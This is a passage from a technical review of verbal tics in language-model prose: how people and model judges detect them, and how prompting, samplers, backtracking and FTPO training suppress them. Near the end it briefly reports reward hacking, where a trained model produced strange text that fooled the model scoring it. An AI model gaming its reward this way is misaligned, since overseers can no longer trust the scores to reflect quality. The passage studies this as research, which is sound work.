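| Structure | Repetition and formulaic patterns | 0.15 | Answers |

Annotators agreed least on Structure, the code closest to verbal tics. Agreement was 0.47 for one pair of annotators and −0.15 for another. Structure also did not significantly predict which news articles the copy-editors called slop. A news article can apparently be formulaic without these readers rejecting it as a whole.

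The copy-editors' verdicts correlated with the number of passages they highlighted (0.70 for news and 0.51 for answers), so the verdicts weren't arbitrary. However, they gave each verdict before they highlighted anything, so they may have looked harder for faults in texts they had already called slop. They also seem to have had different standards. In news, one annotator's verdicts followed density, relevance, factuality and bias, another's followed only density, and the third's didn't significantly follow any code.

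### Recognising a model's writing

People can agree much better on whether a person or a model wrote a text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) tested this with 300 articles, half written by people and half by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro. Each generated article had the same title and subtitle as a human one. Five people who often used models for writing judged every article, without training or feedback, and their majority vote was wrong on one. Four people with little or no such experience judged 60 of the articles. They correctly identified 57% of the generated ones but also labeled about half of the human ones as generated.

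The experienced readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%, so they evidently noticed verbal tics. They didn't all use the same clues. One reader, who took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, caught only 17% of the o1-pro articles. When the researchers told o1-pro to avoid the signs that the readers had listed, that reader caught none, although the majority vote was still right every time. Tics also sometimes misled the readers. When they wrongly flagged a human article, they mentioned vocabulary in 31% of their explanations, typically words such as "crucial".

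Shaib and colleagues' three copy-editors read news articles from this same collection, and their agreement on which were slop was close to chance. By majority vote, five readers could tell almost perfectly whether a human or a machine had written the articles. These results are only loosely comparable, because a majority vote cancels out individual errors and pairwise agreement does not, and because authorship has a right answer for readers to converge on. Still, high accuracy at recognising machine text is not evidence that a reader can score its quality, or that others would accept the score.

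### Automatic metrics and model judges

Shaib and colleagues then tried to predict the copy-editors' verdicts automatically. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen slop text higher than a randomly chosen non-slop text. Guessing gives 0.5. The best result, 0.68 ± 0.09, came from grammatical features such as the depth of each sentence's structure. Vocabulary features did worse.

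They also gave the copy-editors' guide to three models and asked whether each text was slop.

| Judge | Share of texts called slop | Precision | Recall | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8% | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 0.25 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| o3-mini | 7% | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

People had called 34% of these texts slop, so a judge that picked texts at random would have a precision of about 0.34. GPT-5's precision was barely higher. Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models do the task poorly, but the copy-editors agreed with one another no better than the models agreed with them. The models used the label far less often than people did, but the experiment can't establish that a model's verdict is worse than another copy-editor's.

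The highlights are stronger evidence against the models as judges. When GPT-5 had the full guide, at most 16% of the text it highlighted matched the human highlights. A small Qwen model fine-tuned for the task reached 32%, so some of the gap may be due to training.

GPT-5 looked better when it searched for one code at a time. It found at least one fault in 80% of news articles, while people found one in 82%, and it had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.83. A judge that flagged 80% of the articles at random would have similar scores, with a precision of about 0.82 and a recall of about 0.80, though Shaib and colleagues take GPT-5's results as broad agreement with people about which articles contain faults.

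Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o a guidebook of the clues their experienced readers used and told it to reason before answering. It recognised all the articles by GPT-4o and Claude as AI-generated, but only 3% of those that o1-pro had written to avoid the same clues. A judge working from a list of tics can apparently miss text written to avoid them, just as a program that counts them can.

### Changing the style and keeping the content

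To find out whether a judge responds to phrasing, researchers can rewrite a text without altering what it claims. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) sets out such a test for scientific ideas. An idea has a substance *S* and a presentation *T*, and a judge *J* scores it given some background information *K*. If $T_p$ is a new presentation of the same substance, the effect of style is

$$\Delta_p=J(\langle S,T_p\rangle,K)-J(\langle S,T\rangle,K)$$

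and a judge of scientific merit should keep it close to zero. For a judge of verbal tics the target is different. Adding an unneeded tic should lower the score, while adding a useful contrast or transition should not.

In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) rewrote research papers to sound more or less confident, or to have features of native or non-native English, and had several models review the rewritten versions. The models consistently reviewed confident writing more favorably, though the scientific content was meant to be the same.

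Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied preference models, which score answers in place of human raters. According to Shaib and colleagues' summary, these models give too much weight to length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. In part of the study, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs of answers that both lacked a given feature and had a model add it to the answer that lost.

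A model that rewrites an answer may add its own tics. Bharadwaj and colleagues use one prompt to make an answer more agreeable and another to remove agreeable language. Comparing two rewritten versions makes it less likely that a side effect of rewriting explains the difference.

These experiments vary confidence, length or flattery, but not stock phrases themselves. Still, they make it plausible that a model judge would reward a tic that makes an answer sound assured or polished.

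Human voters may also favour longer, more formatted answers. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* analysed votes on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, by adding length and formatting to the statistical model that ranks the chatbots. On its normalised scale, one extra unit of length raised an answer's odds of winning by 28%, and one extra unit of lists raised them by 3%. After this correction, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS acknowledges that the analysis can't rule out the possibility that longer answers were also better.

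A model judge might also favour the style of its own family, since it may not count a phrase it would readily write as a fault. Graphite's scores show no sign of a crude bias of this kind, as Claude Opus 5 rated its own articles as more mannered than those of OpenAI's Astra. But it could still have scored its own articles too leniently, and only scores from judges in other families could show that.

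### The dispute over EQ-Bench's grader

EQ-Bench's Slop Score counts patterns, but its creative writing leaderboard relies on a model judge. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation, says that this judge is based on Claude 3.7 and rewards overwriting. In Surge AI's main example, the prompt asked for a story about leaving high school for college in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. The model that ranked second on EQ-Bench at the time wrote a story with four metaphors in its first five sentences and an ending set years after college. Several professional writers unanimously preferred a plainer story by Gemini 3 Flash.

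EQ-Bench's grader preferred the overwritten story. It marks the strength of each preference with plus signs, and it gave that story 28 across seven criteria, including four for avoiding clichés. The Gemini story got three, one for avoiding verbosity and two for avoiding "poetic overload". The grader therefore detected the overwriting, but the other criteria outweighed it.

Surge also reports that the grader agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time", compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. But "as little as" implies that this was the lowest of several results, and Surge gives neither the others nor the number of comparisons. If the figure comes from 100 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be from 33% to 53%. Surge doesn't report how often its writers agreed with one another. It also gives no data for its claim that many leading AI companies have noticed a negative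 correlation between EQ-Bench scores and good writing.

The case for a model grader is mostly practical. Russell and colleagues spent $4,900 on about 1,740 human judgements of short articles. A leaderboard that adds models every few weeks would need far more judgements, and the same people may not be available each time. A grader also doesn't have to be right about every story. If one model is better on each of 100 prompts and the grader picks that model 60% of the time, with independent errors, it will pick the better model on most prompts in about 97% of such tests.

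However, averaging removes only random errors. With a grader that is right 43% of the time, the better model would win a majority in only about 6% of tests. Graders who consistently prefer metaphor would make this kind of systematic error, so it matters a lot whether Surge's figure is typical.

Surge's alternative, Hemingway-bench, uses over 5,000 blind comparisons by screenwriters, poets, copy-editors and other experienced writers. The writers judge overall quality and eight narrower qualities, including creativity, coherence and verbosity. In the results Surge describes, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 took the top three places, though newer models have since replaced at least some of them.

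Professionals who read slowly are probably better judges of quality than a grader whose scores can be raised by adding metaphors. But Surge selected both the writers and the published examples, and it profits if customers decide that models can't judge prose. Neither leaderboard was designed to measure verbal tics, so even a perfect Hemingway-bench wouldn't show how much a stock phrase lowers readers' opinion of a model.

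### Validating a judge

Before relying on a model judge's tic scores, a study should compare them with scores from people who aren't told which model, if any, wrote each text. Frequent users of language models can often identify the source without labels, so the study can mix in human texts, ask readers at the end who they think wrote each one, and check whether their guesses explain their scores. Several people should score the same texts, because a model that agrees with people as often as they agree with one another is doing as well as the data can show.

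A judge's agreement with people has to hold within a single genre. Suppose people find 60 of 100 advertisements and 20 of 100 manuals formulaic. A judge that labels every advertisement formulaic and every manual clean agrees with them on 140 of the 200 texts, for a kappa of 0.4. That is far higher than Shaib and colleagues' copy-editors reached when labeling slop, but the judge can't tell which advertisements or which manuals are formulaic.

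The scores should also stay similar when the judge or prompt changes. In Russell and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o recognised 71% of the generated articles with a plain prompt and 42% when told to reason first. With both that instruction and the guidebook, it recognised 78%. If scores for verbal tics vary this much, rewording the prompt could reverse a ranking or the result of a suppression experiment that relies on a model-graded rubric. But stability alone is weak evidence that a judge is accurate. GPT-5's highlights stayed broadly the same whether Shaib and colleagues gave it no examples or five, and they matched the human highlights poorly either way.

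## Suppressing phrases during generation

Researchers can put the tics they want to remove on a banlist and try to keep them out of the text during generation. The simplest way is to tell the model what to avoid. Other methods change the probabilities of individual tokens, and the most precise ones go back and replace a banned phrase after it appears.

### Instructions in the prompt

Telling a model not to use a phrase usually means putting the phrase in the prompt, which can backfire. According to *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024), mentioning a topic in a prompt makes a model more likely to bring it up, even if the prompt says to avoid it. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) reports a similar effect after the instruction "do not mention X".

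Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how often such instructions fail. The test used 2,500 prompts with one expected word as the answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Rana told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, not to use that word and sampled 16 answers to each prompt. If *P*₀ is the word's probability without the instruction, the chance that the model uses it anyway is roughly

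$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\,2.95-2.76P_0}}$$

By this formula, a name with an 84% probability, like "Elara" in the earlier example, would still appear about 35% of the time.

The instruction helped much less with words the model was unlikely to use. Among the prompts where *P*₀ was below 20%, it lowered the word's probability by an average of 2 percentage points in 942 cases and raised it by 41 points in the other 62, so the overall average hardly changed. This is a reason not to paste a long banlist into a prompt, because most of its phrases would never have appeared in any one story. But Rana's test is unusually hard because the forbidden word is often the only right answer, while a model told not to write "tapestry" can usually write something else.

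Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, got better results with the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using five related words. They had two open models play it in Italian. With no ban, 25% to 34% of the descriptions followed the rules. When the prompt listed the forbidden words, gemma-3-4b followed the rules 91.2% of the time. The larger gpt-oss-20b did so 97.4% of the time when it could reason before answering and 72.2% when it couldn't. These descriptions were at most 30 words long. A long story with hundreds of banned phrases would give a model many more chances to use one.

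Studies may disagree about backfiring partly because they make different comparisons. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) looked for traces of a forbidden concept inside several models. The traces were weaker than when the prompt simply mentioned the concept, but much stronger than when the prompt left it out. Forbidding a concept therefore seems to keep it active in the model, although it may not appear in the output.

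Prompting is probably worth trying for a few prominent tics, especially with a capable model. Boggia's one-line instruction against "not X, but Y" worked well on the larger Claude models. A vague instruction to avoid clichés, like the one in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, is less reliable.

### Logit bias

A logit bias is a fixed number *b* that the program adds to one token's logit at every step. If the token's probability was *p*, it becomes

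$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{b}}{1-p+p\,e^{b}}$$

The table applies this to the example of a story that has reached the word "Princess", with the bias on "Elara".

| Bias | Elara | Nadia | Freya |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| −2 | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| −5 | 4% | 71% | 26% |
| −100 | practically 0 | 73% | 27% |

A bias of −100, the value that Paech and colleagues tested, effectively bans a token. This works well when the unwanted word is a single token that has no other use. Even then, the banlist may need several entries, because models often have separate tokens for a word with and without a capital letter or a preceding space.

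Banning individual tokens works poorly for words that span several tokens. If "catatonic" splits into "cat" and "atonic", banning "cat" also blocks the word "cat" and every other word that starts with that token. If "atonic" is banned instead, the model can still write "cat" but then can't finish the word it was most likely writing. The problem is worse for phrases, because blocking "voice barely above a whisper" at its first token would mean banning "voice" from the whole story.

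The damage from token banning grows with the length of the banlist, because each new entry can remove another common token. Paech and colleagues found that banning tokens for 2,000 patterns made a model unusable.

### XTC and DRY

Some samplers reduce repetition without a banlist. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann invented two of the best known, XTC and DRY, and several popular programs for running open models include them.

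*XTC* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) describes the "Exclude Top Choices" sampler, which finds every token whose probability is at or above a threshold, such as 10%. If there are at least two, the sampler has a set probability of removing all but the least likely of them. In the "Princess" example, Elara (84%) and Nadia (11%) are above the threshold. With a removal probability of 50%, XTC removes Elara in half of the stories, which raises Nadia's probability to 73% in those stories and lowers Elara's overall probability from 84% to 42%.

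XTC has no information about which words are overused, so it can promote Elara as well as suppress it. If Nadia had 84% and Elara 11%, it would remove Nadia and make Elara the most likely name. XTC also does nothing when the model is nearly certain. If "whisper" has a 95% probability after "voice barely above a", no other token can reach the 10% threshold, so XTC does not remove the cliché.

XTC makes outputs more varied. In tests on four open models, it raised the share of distinct bigrams by 11% to 15%. On the most fully tested model, answers to the same prompt also became less alike. XTC can therefore weaken some habits that recur across outputs, but only by making likely choices less frequent in general. These measures don't compare the text with human writing, so they can't show whether the model's tics became rarer.

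XTC is still more selective than raising the temperature, which alters the probabilities at every step. On an instruction-following test, XTC lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score by 1.7 percentage points, while raising the temperature enough to get a similar gain in distinct bigrams lowered it by 8.8.

DRY is the remedy for loops described earlier. According to Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, if the last *n* tokens also occurred earlier, DRY takes the token that followed them then and lowers its logit by

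$$\lambda\beta^{\,n-L}$$

where *L* is the length at which penalties begin, and λ and β control their size. Suppose λ is 1, β is 2 and *L* is 2, and a story already contains "her voice barely above a whisper". If the model writes "her voice barely above a" again, and each word is one token, then *n* is 5 and the penalty on "whisper" is 8. That divides the odds of "whisper" by about 3,000.

DRY doesn't penalize the first use of a phrase in each story, so it doesn't affect repetition across stories. Even within one story, the model can use a name like "Elara" thirty times without a penalty if different words come before it each time, because the name then doesn't extend a repeated sequence.

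DRY works well for its intended purpose of reducing verbatim repetition. In three small models, it reduced the share of steps that continued a repeated sequence of at least four tokens from 12.4% to 6.5%. With a control that altered the logits equally often but regardless of repetition, the share was 12.1%.

### Going back to replace a phrase

The Antislop sampler by Paech and colleagues uses a banlist but acts only after a whole banned phrase has appeared. It works as follows:

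1. The program generates text and saves the probabilities of the alternatives at each position.
2. It searches the text for anything on the banlist.
3. If it finds a banned phrase, it returns to the phrase's first token, discards everything from there on and lowers that token's probability.
4. It draws a new token from the adjusted probabilities, after excluding implausible candidates.
5. If it draws the same token again, it lets the phrase stand and ignores it at that position from then on. Otherwise, the program could go back to the same place forever.

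If "catatonic" is on the banlist, the program lets the model write "cat" and intervenes only if "atonic" follows. It then goes back and makes "cat" less likely at that position. This may block a harmless word like "cat" there, but the model can still use it everywhere else. The program also checks word boundaries, so a ban on "cat" doesn't affect "cation".

The new probability, before rescaling so that all the probabilities add up to 1, is

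$$p_{\text{new}}=p_{\text{old}}\times10^{-10s}$$

where *s* is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1. This is the same as a logit bias of about −23*s*, so even a fairly weak setting is a substantial push. The method does less damage than a token ban mainly because it applies the bias at one position, and only when the banned phrase has actually appeared.

The filter in step 4, called min-p, excludes every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. Without it, making a token less likely when it had nearly all the probability could leave the program choosing among nonsensical tokens.

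### Soft and hard bans

Paech and colleagues illustrate this with an essay about tapestry weaving. The word "tapestry" is on the banlist, *s* is 0.2 and the min-p fraction is 0.1. The model has written "The art of", and its next token is "Tapestry", with a probability of 0.99. The next most likely token is "Mural", at 0.0005. The program detects the banned word, goes back and calculates

$$0.99\times10^{-10\times0.2}=0.0099$$

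"Tapestry" is still the most likely token. "Mural" has about 5% of its probability, below the 10% that min-p requires, so "Tapestry" is the only candidate left. The program selects it again and keeps it.

Min-p makes a big difference here because all the other tokens together had a probability of 0.01, about the same as the new value for "Tapestry". Without a filter, the program would choose one of them about half the time, though none was likely to make sense.

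This soft ban discourages a phrase but allows it when the model has no good alternative. With *s* at 1, the probability of "Tapestry" would fall by a factor of ten billion. That would be a hard ban in practice, and the essay would have to discuss tapestry weaving without using the word.

Choosing a strength between these is difficult because the result also depends on the other settings. Paech and colleagues published settings for gemma-3-12b with a min-p fraction of 0.01, which would have kept "Mural" as a candidate in the example. With *s* at 0.4 and the original fraction, "Tapestry" would fall to about 0.0001, and "Mural" would become the most likely token.

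Even so, Paech and colleagues found that 0.4 gave the best balance in their tests. It removed 90% of banned patterns from ordinary stories, but fully allowed a banned phrase when the prompt asked for a story that used it exactly three times. The models probably gave those requested phrases an even higher probability than "Tapestry" in the example. A banned phrase may be more likely to be suppressed when the user only hints at a topic than when the user asks for the exact words.

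If the program finds no acceptable replacement, an optional setting lets it relax the sampling rules one by one, including min-p, until it finds a token that isn't banned or runs out of candidates. This removes more tics but risks choosing a word that doesn't fit.

### Backtracking compared with other bans

Candussio and colleagues tested a token ban and a form of backtracking on their Taboo cards. After each complete word, their backtracking program compares the word's stem with the stems of the forbidden words. One entry can therefore cover several forms of a word, whereas an exact banlist needs separate entries for "flicker", "flickered" and "flickering". The table shows the share of descriptions that followed the rules.

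| Method | gemma-3-4b | gpt-oss-20b with reasoning | gpt-oss-20b without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 91.2% | 97.4% | 72.2% |
| Token ban | 98.5% | 92.3% | 82.5% |
| Backtracking | 96.4% | 87.1% | 82.0% |

The bans scored worse than the instruction for gpt-oss-20b with reasoning, but almost all of their failures were descriptions that used the target word itself. Taboo forbids this, but the target wasn't on the list of banned words. The bans blocked the banned words almost perfectly, and the model sometimes used the most obvious word still available.

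Candussio and colleagues also tried to suppress the forbidden words inside gemma-3-4b by pushing its internal activations away from the features associated with those words. Only 55.7% of the resulting descriptions followed the rules. The prompt in that test didn't mention the forbidden words, but the token ban shows that much better control is possible.

### Bans on sentence patterns

Paech and colleagues let the banlist contain regular expressions, including the five described earlier, to catch patterns such as "not X, but Y". The program searches the whole text for matches, finds the token where the earliest match begins and backtracks to it.

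If the model writes "It wasn't a house. It was a warning", the match begins at "wasn't" but isn't complete until the second sentence. The program then discards everything from "wasn't" onward and tries another continuation after "It". Some of the expressions allow more than 100 characters between the two halves, so the program can discard a lot of text for one match.

In a test on qwen3-4b, a small model that overused the pattern, this reduced the number of matches to zero. But the model could still have used the form with a comma, which these expressions miss.

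A hard ban would also remove useful contrasts. A soft ban would keep a contrast only if its first token had no likely alternative, which is a poor test of whether the reader needs the contrast.

### Access and speed

Backtracking requires more access to a model than prompting does. The program needs the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position, and it must be able to make the model continue from a partly written answer. Someone who uses a chatbot through its website has neither kind of access, so they can only change the prompt or edit the result.

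Paech and colleagues released one version of the sampler that runs the model directly and another that connects through an API to a model on a server. The API version needs a server that accepts unfinished text and returns the top candidates with their probabilities. In the published settings, it saves 20 candidates per position. It can draw a replacement from this list without contacting the server again, but it can't choose a word outside it.

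The main drawback is speed, because the program may backtrack hundreds of times in one output and discards generated text each time. The API version discards more text because it checks for banned phrases only after each chunk, which is 20 tokens long in the published settings. DRY adds less than 3% to the running time because it never discards text.

In tests on a single Nvidia H100 chip, banning 1,000 patterns cut throughput by 69%, so the same amount of text would take about three times as long to generate. Banning 8,000 patterns cut throughput by up to 96%, which would make generation take up to 25 times as long. Paech and colleagues call these worst cases, because few users need such long banlists, and suggest that building the sampler into the server software would make it faster. For a service that answers millions of requests, though, even a threefold slowdown would be expensive,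 which is a strong reason to train the model to avoid the phrases instead.

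## Training a model to drop its tics

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers it computes with, so the trained model runs at its normal speed and needs no special sampler. But a tic is often the wording a model is most likely to produce, and changing that can damage the rest of its writing.

### Why the changes are large

Suppose again that a story has reached "Princess" and the only candidates are "Elara", "Nadia" and "Freya", with logits of 5, 3 and 2, which give Elara a probability of 84%. For Nadia's logit to exceed Elara's by 2, the gap between them has to change by 4. If this is done entirely by lowering Elara's logit from 5 to 1, Elara's probability falls to 9%. By contrast, suppressing a word the model would choose 1% of the time would redistribute only 1% of the probability.

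A logit bias could make the same change without altering any other logit. Training can't, because the same weights produce every logit in every context, so a large change to what follows "Princess" can affect how the model writes about anything else. Paech and colleagues warn that such changes can make a model collapse.

### Unlikelihood training

Ordinary training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the next token of an example text. Unlikelihood training, which Paech and colleagues trace to work by Welleck and others in 2020, adds a penalty for giving a high probability to unwanted tokens. The original targets were faults such as repetitive loops, and Li and others soon extended the method to dialogue, with penalties on chosen tokens or n-grams. For an unwanted token with probability *p*, the usual penalty is

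$$-\log(1-p)$$

The penalty is 1.83 for a token with a probability of 84% and 0.01 for one at 1%, so it falls almost entirely on the tokens the model uses most. But it reaches zero only when the token's probability does, so even an occasional Elara is penalised. The penalty also doesn't specify which names should replace Elara. Training pushes the other tokens up in proportion to their current probability, so Nadia would get nearly three times as much of the upward push as Freya.

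### DPO on a single token

The chosen and rejected answers in a DPO pair can be identical except for their last token. In the example, both would begin with the same unfinished story, but one would end in "Nadia" and the other in "Elara".

With such a pair, the DPO loss depends on only two logits. Let Δ be the chosen token's logit minus the rejected token's, and Δ₀ the same gap before training. The loss is

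$$\log\left(1+e^{-\beta(\Delta-\Delta_0)}\right)$$

and the strength with which it pushes the two logits apart is

$$\frac{\beta}{1+e^{\beta(\Delta-\Delta_0)}}$$

The push never reaches zero. With β at 0.1, the value Paech and colleagues used in their main tests, the push still has 80% of its original strength after the gap has changed by 4 logits, when Nadia is already seven times as likely as Elara. After a change of 10 logits, it still has 54%.

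A larger β makes the push fade sooner. With β at 1, less than 4% of it remains after a shift of 4 logits. In one test, DPO with this setting kept the writing score within 1% of the original but removed only 74.7% of banned patterns. The method that Paech and colleagues designed to replace DPO removed 94.4%.

The loss also contains only those two logits, so it doesn't directly penalise side effects on the rest of the vocabulary. It doesn't require the chosen token to become more likely. If Nadia's logit falls by 1 and Elara's falls by 5, the loss improves as much as if Nadia's had risen by 4 and Elara's had stayed the same.

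### Collecting examples for FTPO

Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) also trains on the last token of an unfinished text, but it uses several chosen tokens at once. Paech and colleagues get the examples from their backtracking sampler. Whenever the sampler goes back to replace a banned phrase, the program saves three things:

- the prompt and the text up to the point where the phrase began
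- the phrase's first token, as the rejected token
- other tokens that passed the min-p filter at that point, as the chosen tokens

In their example, the text is "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token is "Elara" and the chosen tokens are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". The chosen tokens are other plausible continuations according to the model's own probabilities, and nobody has judged them to be better names. Training on several of them spreads Elara's probability across them, which makes it less likely that one overused name will replace another.

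For a longer phrase, the rejected token can be an ordinary word. If the model writes "heart hammered against her ribs", the rejected token is "heart", although "heart" could have started a good sentence there. The damage is limited because training lowers the probability of "heart" mainly after similar text.

The published settings for gemma-3-12b discard any example with fewer than four chosen tokens. This leaves out cases like the essay on tapestry weaving, where the model had no plausible alternative to "Tapestry". The program also thins out the most common rejected tokens so that a few tics don't dominate the data, and it keeps at most 12,000 examples.

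In the main tests on gemma-3-12b, Paech and colleagues trained an adapter on only the last five layers and the output layer, which produces the logits. They stopped training when preference accuracy, the share of cases in which the chosen tokens scored higher than the rejected ones, reached 85%. The suppression rate, the percentage fall in banned patterns relative to the original model, was 83% to 92%, depending on the length of the banlist. Llama 3.3 70B was more easily damaged, so they trained only its output layer and got a suppression rate of 66%.

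The trained gemma's fingerprint was also closer to those of human authors than any other tested model's. However, the comparison favours it because its training targeted the same kinds of words and phrases that a fingerprint records.

### The preference loss

FTPO's loss has three parts. The first pushes each chosen token *c* above the rejected token *r* by a margin *m*, which is 2 logits by default. If $z_c$ and $z_r$ are their logits, the gap is $\Delta_c=z_c-z_r$, and the preference loss is

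$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}=\frac{\sum_c w_c\log\left(1+e^{\,m-\Delta_c}\right)}{\sum_c w_c}$$

The weight $w_c$ depends on how far the token is from the margin:

$$w_c=\min\left(1,\max\left(0,\frac{m-\Delta_c}{m}\right)\right)$$

If Nadia is ahead of Elara by 0.5, its weight is (2 − 0.5)/2 = 0.75. The table adds two other names at a hypothetical point in training.

| Chosen token | Gap over "Elara" | Weight | Loss before weighting |
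|---|---|---|---|
| Freya | −1 | 1 | 3.05 |
| Nadia | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.70 |
| Isolde | 2.5 | 0 | 0.47 |

The preference loss is (1 × 3.05 + 0.75 × 1.70)/1.75, or about 2.47. Isolde has passed the margin, so it no longer contributes to the loss, and training concentrates on Freya and Nadia.

The weight only partly tapers the loss in the way Paech and colleagues describe. Because the formula divides by the sum of the weights, they affect how the loss is shared among the chosen tokens more than they affect its total. If Nadia were the only token still short of the margin, its weight would cancel out, and the loss would fall from 1.70 to only 0.69 as Nadia approached the margin, then drop to zero when Nadia reached it. Whether the loss tapers or drops suddenly, training stops pushing a token once it reaches the margin, which is the main difference from DPO.

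### The two penalties

The other two parts of the loss keep the logits close to their original values, $z^0$. One covers the target tokens *T*, which are the chosen tokens and the rejected one:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{target}}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j\in T}\max\left(|z_j-z_j^0|-\tau,\,0\right)^2$$

Here τ is a free allowance, 0.5 logits in the published settings. The other penalty covers all the remaining tokens *N* and has no allowance:

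$$\mathcal L_{\text{other}}=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j\in N}\left(z_j-z_j^0\right)^2$$

The total is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}+0.05\,\mathcal L_{\text{target}}+0.4\,\mathcal L_{\text{other}}$$

If every target logit moved by 4, the target penalty would add 0.05 × 3.5², or 0.61, whereas the same move in every other logit would add 0.4 × 4², or 6.4, through the second penalty. The target logits can therefore move fairly freely while the rest stay in place.

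The second penalty protects the vocabulary as a whole much better than it protects any one word, because it is an average. In a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, a single unrelated token that moved by 4 logits would add only about 0.00003 to the penalty.

Both penalties apply to logits because probabilities must add up to 1. When Elara's logit falls by 4 in the "Princess" example, the probability of every other token rises almost sixfold, even if no other logit changes. A penalty on changes in probability would count those rises as drift and push unrelated logits down.

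### What happens without the safeguards

Paech and colleagues tested the safeguards by changing one at a time. They trained gemma-3-12b on 10,000 examples and stopped if preference accuracy reached 95%. GPT-5 scored the writing. The last three columns give the average change in the logits.

| Setting | Writing score | Suppression rate | Chosen | Rejected | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.8 | 0% | | | |
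| Default settings | 67.9 | 84.5% | +1.23 | −3.93 | −0.26 |
| No margin clipping | 19.6 | 98.2% | +1.48 | −7.02 | −0.35 |
| No target penalty | 39.7 | 94.5% | −2.91 | −8.31 | −3.17 |
| Target penalty eight times as strong | 69.7 | 55.9% | +1.18 | −1.50 | +0.07 |

"No margin clipping" means a margin of 16 instead of 2, so training kept widening the gap until a chosen token was about nine million times as likely as the rejected one. The model ended up repeating single words. It had the highest suppression rate in the table, but that rate means little on its own, because a model that repeats one word also avoids nearly everything on a banlist.

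Removing the target penalty damaged the model differently. The writing score fell by 28 points, even though the gap between chosen and rejected tokens widened by an average of 5.4 logits, only slightly more than the 5.2 with the default settings. The large average fall in the other logits can't explain this by itself, because lowering every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. The harm probably came from uneven changes that don't show up in the averages.

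Paech and colleagues say in the text of the October 2025 version that removing the target penalty lowered writing quality by 71%. Their table shows a fall from 67.80 to 39.65, which is 42%. Writing quality fell by 71%, from 67.80 to 19.57, without margin clipping, so they appear to have reported the figure for the wrong experiment.

The strongest penalty kept the writing intact but prevented much of the learning. Preference accuracy reached only 74%, and nearly half of the banned patterns remained.

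### FTPO and repetition loops

FTPO has also reduced loops, which, like tics, begin at an identifiable token. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, written mainly by Paech, describes tests on small reasoning models that sometimes repeat a passage until they run out of space. The method finds the first token of the first repeat, rejects it and supplies up to 20 alternatives. On hard maths and coding prompts, the share of answers with loops fell from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of Liquid AI's model and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B.

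Liquid AI's best stopping point was very different. It usually stopped training when the chosen tokens were winning in 35% of cases, because longer training tended to damage the model and often created new loops. Loops most often began with "the" (11% of cases), which is harder for a model to avoid than a name like "Elara". Settings that work for a list of fictional names may therefore be too aggressive for tics built from common words.

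### Training on whole passages

FTPO needs a token at which the tic begins, so it suits names and fixed phrases better than "not X, but Y", which can start with almost any wording. Boggia tried to reduce this pattern by training on whole passages. DPO made it more common, while supervised fine-tuning on plain rewrites almost eliminated it. Supervised fine-tuning gave the model only plain passages to imitate. DPO may have failed because the two passages in each pair differ in dozens of places, so the model can learn to tell them apart without learning which difference matters.

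### Removing the cause

Developers can also look for what in training causes a tic. For example, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Responses with the optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate in other responses.

OpenAI compared outputs for the same tasks with and without creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The habit then spread to responses without that personality. OpenAI attributes the spread partly to a feedback loop, in which outputs containing the rewarded words became training examples for later models.

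OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out training data that contained creature words, but it has published no measurement of how well the filter worked. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI attributes to withdrawing the Nerdy personality. GPT-5.5 never had that personality but still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. A word filter can also remove legitimate uses. OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were tics too, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

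### Rewards that penalise tics

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Echo-N1* (2025) reports that rewarding text for sounding human led to reward hacking when a language model gave the scores. The scores kept rising while the trained model produced strange text that fooled the scoring model.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, use a model judge only to subtract points. In their method, Dynalize, a reward model trained on human preferences scores each answer. Every five training steps, another model reads 32 recent answers, looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour, and can add one penalty to a list. A smaller model then checks every answer against the list. The final reward is

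$$r=r_{\text{RM}}-0.5\,k$$

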